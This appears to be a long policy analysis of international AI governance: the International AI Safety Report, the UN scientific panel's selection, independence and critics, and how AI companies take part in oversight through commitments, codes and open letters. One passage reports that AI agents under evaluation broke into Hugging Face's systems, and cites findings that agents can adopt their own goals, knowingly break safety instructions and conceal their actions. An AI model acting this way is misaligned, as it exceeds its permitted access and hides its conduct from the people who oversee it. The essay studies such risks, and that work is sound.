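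The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, concentrates power in its chair, Yoshua Bengio, whom Britain appointed. Under the rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which meets at least twice during each report to comment on drafts. If the advisers cannot agree, the chair decides, so governments cannot remove text themselves. An adviser who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

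The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an official guide to the process, lists 30 countries on the advisory panel, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments chose different kinds of people, with Canada nominating its chief science adviser and Brazil a university professor, according to the UK government's list of advisers for the report. The advisers are also supposed to promote the findings at home, which gives governments a modest stake in a text they do not control.

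This arrangement speeds up the work and helps keep governments away from the wording, but it relies heavily on one person selected by one government. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the independent experts "collectively" had full discretion over its content, although under the rules the chair, Bengio, made the final decisions. The difference may have been small in practice, but it would matter to someone who thought that Bengio, who has signed several statements on extreme risks, was too worried about them.

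Britain also still hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, in its AI Security Institute, and commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as an arrangement until a "suitable long-term international home" is agreed. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That helps its credibility, but more than 160 countries nominated nobody to advise on it, so its legitimacy is much weaker outside the Bletchley group.

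### How the UN chose forty people

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an attempt to include the rest of the world. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed both a scientific panel and the dialogue that now receives the panel's annual report.

Oweke recalls that during the negotiations to establish the panel there was wide agreement on protecting it from large technology companies, but governments disagreed about protecting it from their own influence. Developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was negotiating for the developing countries, so "tenuous"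 may understate the influence they sought.

Both sides had a reasonable case. A formal channel lets well-meaning governments point out neglected problems, but it also lets other governments try to bury findings. Richer countries, however, could do without one, because most of the leading AI researchers already live in them and share many of their concerns. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the panel with Bengio, later told the General Assembly that developing countries understood better than anyone what it meant to depend on systems they had not built and could not inspect.

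Richer countries got most of what they wanted. The AI panel is not overseen by an assembly of governments like the one that sets the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left it to write its own procedures. This gives the members unusual freedom, but if someone questions a procedure, they cannot defend it by saying that governments chose it.

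The UN invited applications in the autumn of 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, considered government nominations and the applicants' expertise, region and gender, then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names for 40 places. Governments could accept or reject the list but could not choose between candidates. The Secretary-General and UN staff therefore made the most important choices, and they faced less pressure to defend them than a minister would.

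In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Euronews reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote. The support of three-fifths of UN members gives the panel a broader mandate than the Safety Report has, but the panel lacks the approval of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel, but like all its members they serve in a personal capacity.

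The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two members of any nationality. But a member's nationality is an imperfect guide to whose research they know best. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal as a professor at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. They may understand their home countries' needs very well, but a panel could meet every rule on regional balance and still draw mostly on work from rich universities. In June 2026 the EU asked the co-chairs how they would take account of institutions with fewer resources.

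### Who employs the members and who pays for the panel

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company. Among the other members, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI models, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

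The panel needs some people who know how companies build and test their models. But four members can soften a paragraph even though they cannot outvote the other 36, because a few persistent objections can be enough in a group that tries to reach consensus. There is no evidence that any of the four did this. Oweke nevertheless doubts that the panel can shield its members from undue influence, and notes that people have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, a UN official told reporters that the members would not be paid. They therefore continue to depend on their usual employers for income.

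The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, suggested a stricter arrangement while governments were still negotiating. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies and civil society would each have had an advisory council, and a working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. The experts could then have learned from companies without giving company employees a part in approving the final text. The initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also proposed a separate Advisory Council that could review the annual report and add footnotes. This was meant to give governments an outlet for their concerns and to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

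The UN chose to manage conflicts of interest instead of excluding people who might have them. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have also promised, under the UN's rules for outside experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise is not enough on its own, because an employee of Meta can keep it and still see the industry as an insider does.

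Money is another possible source of influence. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology industry. It does not state how much they gave or whether they set conditions. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that a three-day meeting in Madrid had been crucial to the report, and asked governments to pay for more such meetings.

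Governments also worried about the UN's own influence. UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and Oweke writes that some lobby governments to get more of both. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to provide only administrative help, and did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide it. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, together with staff from other agencies. The UN responds that the secretariat does not direct the science and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Three people who helped with drafting took instructions on content from the panel and reported to the UN's university only on administrative matters.

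### Evidence without recommendations

On 19 June 2026, before the panel published anything, its co-chairs took questions from governments. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Uruguay asked on behalf of the G77 and China whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, a member of the same bloc, warned the panel to avoid "policy prescription". Bengio agreed with India, saying that if the panel made recommendations, it would quickly become politicised and find it harder to stick to the evidence. He said countries could bring their own values and preferences to the Global Dialogue.

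This division of labour avoids the main weakness of the argument from expertise, because the experts describe the danger and let others decide how much of it to accept. But it disappoints governments that have no AI experts of their own. For a small country, a finding that agents are hard to control may be much less useful than advice on what its regulator should do about them. Bengio's partial answer was that scientists can at least identify the risks with the highest stakes, so that governments can consider them before the evidence is complete.

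It is also difficult to keep evidence separate from advice. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, mostly at the company level, and found that few include a measure of whether they work. Institutions that could test models independently "remain embryonic". These are findings of fact, but anyone who accepts them will probably conclude that governments leave too much to developers.

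In a few places the panel went further. It called for more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and described a platform based at the UN as "one promising option" that would complement other forums. Someone who already distrusts the UN's part in the panel will notice that a group with a UN secretariat called a new role for the UN promising. That does not show that any official suggested the idea, but an outsider cannot find out where it came from. Critics may also treat the panel's ideas as proposals regardless of its mandate. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of AI.

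Even a definition can affect who seems responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality ends up being political, because governments may copy the omission into their policies. The criticism of the definition is fair, but it is too harsh as a criticism of the whole report. The panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and also discusses developers' legal accountability.

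### The criticism from Umeå

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden, made the most thorough criticism of the panel's independence a week after the report appeared. They objected that the public had to take that independence on trust. They did not doubt the members' integrity or claim that anyone had captured the panel. They were hardly opposed to the idea of a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed it.

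The AI panel collects its members' declarations of interests but has not published them. Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The Umeå researchers want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can make members stand aside when they have a conflict of interest.

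The panel does not appear to have answered them directly. The closest thing to a reply is Ressa's statement to governments three weeks earlier that members update their disclosures continually, that the panel limits access to its meetings and documents, and that members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. These measures are useful protections against interference and let members check each other, but they don't help a reader find out whether the person who wrote a passage on open models owns shares in a company that releases such models.

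The panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but its report offers a "broad consensus" and a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues think this plays down the differences governments most need to see. Bengio said in June that each member could approve or reject the finished text, and that the report would record any rejection at the end. Nobody rejected it. No member had a veto, so one person could not block a conclusion that most of the others supported.

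The lack of dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Rejecting a whole report because of one paragraph is a drastic step, especially after months of work with the other authors. An adviser to the Safety Report can object to a single point in a footnote, which is a much milder step. Ressa also acknowledged that consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, governments cannot tell whether the panel left out a danger because the evidence was poor or because some members would not accept it.

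The panel was more open about gaps in the research. It lists several subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI helps people make biological weapons. It does not say how its 40 members would judge the limited research on these subjects.

The Umeå researchers' third complaint was that they could find no explanation of why the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Bengio had told governments that the panel as a whole chose its seven themes for their relevance to policy. Several of these themes, such as human rights and child safety, are about present harms, and the report has long passages on sexual deepfakes, chatbots and neglected languages, so whether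 it is unbalanced is a matter of judgement. India was worried about a different imbalance and wanted equal attention for AI's benefits. Publishing a method for ranking topics would help the panel answer both criticisms.

The question is more pressing because Bengio has a leading role in both of the main international assessments of AI, as chair of the Safety Report and co-chair of the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its findings on governance, including the dilemma that policymakers can act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. Ministers should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

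Finally, the researchers pointed out that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, is a weaker one, because the panel cites work by METR, an outside evaluator. The general point is sound but difficult to act on. The panel's job is to summarise existing research, and companies hold much of the information about the most capable models, so without their evidence it would have little to say about frontier AI. It could at least mark which claims rest on a company's own tests and say how much it discounted them.

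Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel was too dismissive of laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. They feared that governments would turn to improvised measures instead. They cited an American export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed it at their own discretion. The panel actually found little evidence on how well existing instruments work, which is more a reason to study them than to abandon them.

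The panel could adopt some of the remedies from Umeå without anyone's permission, such as explaining its methods and showing disagreement. Only governments and the UN could replace donations from individual countries with a common fund, or separate the secretariat from an office that has its own policy aims. The proposal to publish records of the panel's deliberations needs more care, because a member who lives under a repressive government may speak freely only if officials at home cannot find out who said what. Ressa has personal experience of a government that tried to jail a critic. The panel could publish its evidence, the reviewers' comments and its reasons for each decision without attaching names to the arguments.

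### Speed, and what has happened since July

The main argument for the panel's design is that it lets the panel work quickly, on a wide range of subjects, without needing any government to approve its wording. Its members produced the preliminary report about four months after their first meeting, through more than 60 online meetings and the one in Madrid. Oweke considers the panel less burdened than the IPCC, and thinks no equivalent body could replace it if it failed to gain authority.

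An incident soon tested this in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents. The panel also suggested that AI safety may now concern the collective security of states, and not only how companies govern themselves.

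The IPCC's procedure probably could not have produced such a brief within a few months. It would have let the American government, which had voted against the panel's members, contest every sentence about an American company. But the panel released an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that its briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. That is a drawback when the findings are this serious and concern one company's failure. The panel did take some care to separate what the incident showed from what might happen later, and it declined to predict a severe loss of control.

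Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties do not show that donors changed any of the panel's findings. But the Umeå researchers had asked in July for the information readers needed to judge whether they had, and it would have been better for the panel to publish it than to leave the subject to a journalist.

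The panel still has time to improve its procedures before its first full report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. Bengio has mentioned a possible system for consulting outside experts. This could also provide some of the independent review that there was too little time for in the preliminary report.

Governments will get another opportunity to shape the panel when its members' terms end, which Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says will be on 11 February 2029. Guterres, who proposed the current members, is stepping down after ten years, and if the procedure stays the same, a later Secretary-General will draw up the next list of 40. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. Each of the five permanent members of the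 Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. The United States is one of them, so although it lost the vote on the panel by 117 to 2, it has far more influence over who proposes the next members than most of the countries that voted in favour.

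## AI companies as participants and as the parties overseen

In most arrangements for governing AI, companies take part as organizations, even though the rules being discussed would often apply to them. The UN's scientific panel is an exception, because the company employees on it serve as individuals. Employers at the International Labour Organization also help discuss rules that would apply to them, but workers' delegates there have as many votes as they do. AI companies rarely face a counterpart with equal voting power.

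### What companies know

The usual argument for including companies is that they know things about AI that governments don't, that rules written without this knowledge may be unworkable, and that companies will have to carry out the rules. CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, made a similar argument to the UN before the Geneva dialogue, saying that companies' experience building and deploying AI systems is needed to make policies "workable in practice".

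Companies know more about their AI systems than outsiders do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research organisation GovAI, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use their models internally. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model will not learn whether the company lets AI agents work on its own systems with too many permissions and too little monitoring.

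AI companies' knowledge of their systems is a reason to get information from them, but a seat in a negotiation is a poor way to do that. An executive at a meeting chooses which facts to mention, whereas an inspector can ask for the others. The operator of an American nuclear power plant knows the plant better than the regulator does, so the regulator stations its own inspectors there and doesn't need to give the operator a vote on the safety rules. Companies' knowledge is also limited, since a developer may understand its model very well and still know little about what happens when a welfare office in another country uses it to assess claims.

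The claim about workable rules is harder to judge, because "unworkable" can mean technically impossible, expensive, or just inconvenient for one company. Governments can partly sort these out by comparing what different companies are willing to accept. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, examined the policy statements of five large developers and found that they disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to stop the release of a model:

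- Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
- OpenAI wants the American government's existing testing centre to become its central testing body, but does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release.
- Google proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own models.
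- Microsoft, in a plan from 2023, favours licences for deploying models and for the data centres that train them.
- Meta rejects review before release, and warns that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead.

If one developer says it could accept a rule, another's claim that no developer could is less convincing. Comparing companies' statements in this way is less useful for rules that suit all five companies but burden their smaller competitors. CCIA itself told the UN that small and medium-sized firms are underrepresented in these discussions.

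These disagreements also make it hard to say who would fill a seat for "industry". On 24 July 2026, a letter organised by Microsoft defended open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, and that OpenAI joined later. Willison thought the letter was meant to prevent American restrictions on open models. A few days later, senior staff at several developers signed a very different letter about being able to slow AI development.

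Taxpayers also have to carry out tax rules, but finance ministries don't treat that as a reason to negotiate the rules with each of them. The case for giving AI companies a say because they must implement the rules is stronger where nobody can force them to comply. When a small country deals with a foreign developer, for example, cooperation may be all the government can get. The government then has a good reason to talk to the company, but no assurance that the company's influence will improve the rules.

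Companies may also be less hostile to binding rules than their trade associations suggest. *Tech at the Table*, a September 2026 paper from NYU CIC, the New York University centre that studied the UN dialogue, surveyed 32 private-sector actors. Their most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes, both for them and for the public. The sample is small, that answer may not have had a majority, and firms that respond to a survey on accountability probably favour it more than most firms do. Still, governments shouldn't assume that every company opposes binding rules.

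### "On equal footing with governments"

CCIA asked the UN to let industry take part "on equal footing with governments", alongside academics and civil society. It wanted every group to help set the agenda, submit written views, and join both the plenary and smaller discussions.

CCIA's request for equal footing is more modest than it sounds, because CCIA also wanted the Dialogue to avoid "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". Equal footing in such a meeting would mean an equal chance to inform and advise. The civil society groups that asked for half of the session time in Geneva wanted something similar. CCIA and these groups differ more over where decisions should be made. CCIA wanted national rules to draw on voluntary standards from "market-driven bodies", such as a joint committee of two international standards organisations. Companies supply many of the engineers who write such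 standards, so they would have more power in those bodies than in a crowded UN meeting.

CCG, an Indian university centre, and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the same consultation for nearly the opposite. They wanted all stakeholder groups to work out concrete commitments for states and companies, with ways to hold both to those commitments.

The main objection to a larger role for companies is capture, which can happen without bribery or bad faith. Officials who depend on a company for information may come to see the problem as its staff do, and some will hope to work there. An organisation may also need the company's help for other purposes, as McNeil argues about the UN in Tech Policy Press. The UN wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which takes investment, computing power and expertise that a few large firms control. A global AI fund that relied on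 those firms for donations could leave countries more dependent on them, and an organisation that needs a company's computing power for its development work has a reason to oversee that company less strictly.

Critics make two further complaints about the power of AI executives, and the second is stronger. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that the heads of three leading American developers published "what amounts to a governance regime in installments" in June and July 2026. But anyone may publish a proposal, and public proposals are easier to criticize than private ones. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, is more worried about private meetings in which executives and American officials make decisions without political accountability. Austin's example is the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, who said that the world should accept "some bad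 things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Altman is entitled to that opinion, but voters have not given him the authority to act on it for everyone else.

Excluding companies from formal talks would not end those private meetings, and might make them more important. NYU CIC describes companies' participation in international AI governance as already well established but "institutionally undefined and unstructured". It proposes defining each company's role in advance, requiring reports that outsiders can assess, and building accountability into the arrangement. This proposal is sensible but incomplete. A company could have a duty to supply information and a right to comment publicly on a draft rule, without any say in whether the rule passes. In practice, companies have taken part in at least four other ways, most of which require less of them.

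### Promises made at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most detailed set of promises that AI companies have collectively made to governments. Sixteen companies accepted them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. The twenty included the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

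Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, which weakens a promise that is strong on paper. Governments could offer input "as appropriate". The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks and checking that the company followed its framework, so a company that involved none of them could comply by saying so.

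The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest to check, and a large minority of the companies broke it. The evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. By the Paris deadline, xAI had only a draft, and it did not finish its framework until August that year.

Even the published frameworks left out a lot. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They were low partly because the test was demanding, and no company at Seoul had promised to meet SaferAI's criteria. But companies also generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which is harder to excuse because specifying them was close to the core of what they had promised.

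Finding out whether a company obeys its own framework is harder still. The best comparable evidence concerns the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public behaviour in 2025, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%. The researchers could only count what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly. This limits the study, but it is also a problem with the promises, because the public has no better information than the researchers had.

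A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed a different weakness in the Seoul commitments, which is that no one had the job of deciding whether Google had kept them. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and maintained that it was keeping them.

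Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as four of the largest developers did with their pledges to pause. A company has the most reason to rewrite its pledge when it is close to a threshold and behind a competitor, which is also when the pledge would be most useful to everyone else.

The commitments gave most of the leading developers a common type of document, the safety framework, which lawmakers in the EU and California then used as a starting point for legal duties. They would have found it harder to require such frameworks if none had existed.

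Companies and governments have nevertheless continued to make voluntary arrangements. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order rules out mandatory licensing and gives no purpose for those 30 days other than determining which models the scheme covers. In September, the heads of several frontier companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research, one of the organisations that might do this work, welcomed the promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

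The newest promises are the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories. A British charity, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text, although the headline credits the UK with securing the pledges. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the American National Security Agency, argued that voluntary commitments are a start, but that real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

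### Reports that nobody audits

A company takes on a little more when it reports on its practices, because it has to answer the same questions as its competitors. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, developed through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Organisations fill in a long questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

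Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea. Anyone can read their answers side by side, which the Seoul companies did not make possible. But the organisations describe their own practices and the OECD does not audit them, so a reader can learn that a company says it tests for biological risks but not whether the tests are any good. Companies can also choose not to take part.

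This is roughly what CCIA likes about the Hiroshima process, which it recommended to the UN as a "useful, flexible reference point" that avoids "more prescriptive or burdensome reporting requirements". Flexibility is defensible, since a heavier questionnaire might have attracted fewer companies, and governments were still learning what to ask. But the requirements CCIA wants to avoid would probably include providing the evidence readers need to check the companies' answers.

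Officials updated the framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The new version uses additional sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging companies to classify AI incidents using the OECD's existing categories. Both changes should help, because a company's account of its safety work is easier to assess alongside a record of what went wrong. However, when the G7 leaders met in France a month later, their texts did not mention the process.

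### Drafting the European code

The EU gave companies a larger part in writing rules that have legal consequences. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out ways to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a provider signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them.

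Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Work began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, split into four working groups. They included model providers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations. The experts published three drafts for comment, then released the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

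Formally, a campaign group and OpenAI could both comment on every draft. In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the companies had much better access. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while other participants often had to type questions into an online tool during large meetings and hope that enough people voted for them.

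Part of this inequality comes from the AI Act itself. Under the Act, officials may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The wording recalls the "respective roles" of the Tunis Agenda. Separate workshops can also be defended on practical grounds. The section on severe risks applies to only a handful of companies, and an expert who wants to know how long a certain test takes will learn more from those companies' engineers than from a call with hundreds of people.

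That defence applies to questions of fact, but it does not justify giving companies a private opportunity to argue for weaker duties. Publishing notes of what they said in the workshops would have been easy. Without them, other participants could see that a duty had changed between two drafts but not who had asked for the change.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. The final code requires providers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The complaint about access could still be valid, because a company can gain a great deal in a negotiation and still dislike the outcome.

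A provider that refuses to sign the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. The companies could advise on the draft and decline to sign it, but they could not vote it down or exempt themselves from the Act. Of the arrangements described here, this one protects best against regulatory capture, although it depends on the Commission being willing to use its powers against companies that European businesses and governments rely on.

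### A seat beside heads of government

In June 2026, France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in Évian. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The guests came from the large American developers, Salesforce, France's Mistral AI and several start-ups. The subjects were regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

The lunch involved no vote, so formally the executives could only inform and advise. But they could do so directly with the decision-makers, before those decision-makers had settled their views.

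It is unclear what came of it. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In the one on protecting children online, they supported safety by design and age-appropriate AI systems, which may have pleased some of the guests and irritated others. They also favoured harmonised rules across advanced economies over separate national ones. Technology companies have long held that position, but governments have their own reasons for wanting harmonised rules.

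*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) described the Évian lunch as a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful" and contrasted it with the UN's scientific panel. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies helped to found, and is hardly hostile to business. The description omits the leaders of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, whose countries France involved throughout the summit's discussions. But Finlay was right that executives met the leaders while the people who could have contradicted them were elsewhere.

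A more permanent arrangement, the AI for Good Global Commission, followed within weeks. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, the head of Salesforce, Marc Benioff, and the head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched it on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

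The commission first met on 8 July and gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its membership suits that purpose, because companies that sell chips or cloud computing can help with access. The ITU and UNESCO already run a similar commission on broadband. The commission would be a much worse place to discuss limits on frontier AI, because several of its members would be subject to those limits, and Tanner and colleagues mention no union, consumer group or independent scientist in their description of it. Nobody has asked the commission to set such limits, but leaders who get used to settling questions of access with these executives may turn to the same group on safety.

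### Four letters about oversight

Between July and October 2026, four groups published open letters asking for stronger oversight of AI. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares them. Company employees wrote *Pacing the Frontier* with support from two non-profits. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations wrote *Trust Needs Evidence*. MAP-AI, a joint project of the Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative, published *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

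| Letter | Signatories by November 2026 | Addressee | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | The US government | Support for international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development |
| *Minimum Conditions* (September) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Frontier AI companies | Deep access for independent evaluators, and protection from interference |
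| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and government representatives | Stated as principles for AI evaluation generally | Independent evaluation to shared standards, so that results are comparable between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights* (October) | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Governments, companies and the UN | Rules based on international human rights law and made through open processes |

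The employees' letter had 1,134 signatures on the day Stan (2026) reported it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number grew quickly. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is strong evidence against relying on self-regulation, because the people who would have to keep a company's promise to pause say that competition makes it hard to keep. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

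The employees asked for tools but did not yet ask anyone to use them, which probably made the letter easier to sign. They also addressed only the American government. An international effort that begins in Washington may be the most realistic, but people in other countries would have to hope that the American government considered their interests.

The *Minimum Conditions* letter is the most specific of the four. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, set five conditions in response to the companies' promise to admit outside evaluators. First, evaluators must be independent of the company and keep full editorial control. Second, a company should admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Third, evaluators must be able to publish their findings,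 after a limited period for removing sensitive details, and to speak directly to the company's board. Fourth, the company must not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome conclusions. Fifth, evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

Under these conditions, evaluators could check a company and let the public know if they found a model dangerous, but they could not stop the company from releasing it. The signatories accept that such evaluations should complement other oversight, not replace it.

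Evaluators can be captured too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found many ties to AI companies among the donors and staff of the forum's twelve member organisations. For example, Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, now leads Guidelight, one of the two non-profits that supported the employees' letter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found gaps in the forum's standard for independence. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses jobs they recently left, past consulting work and job offers they are still considering, and the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

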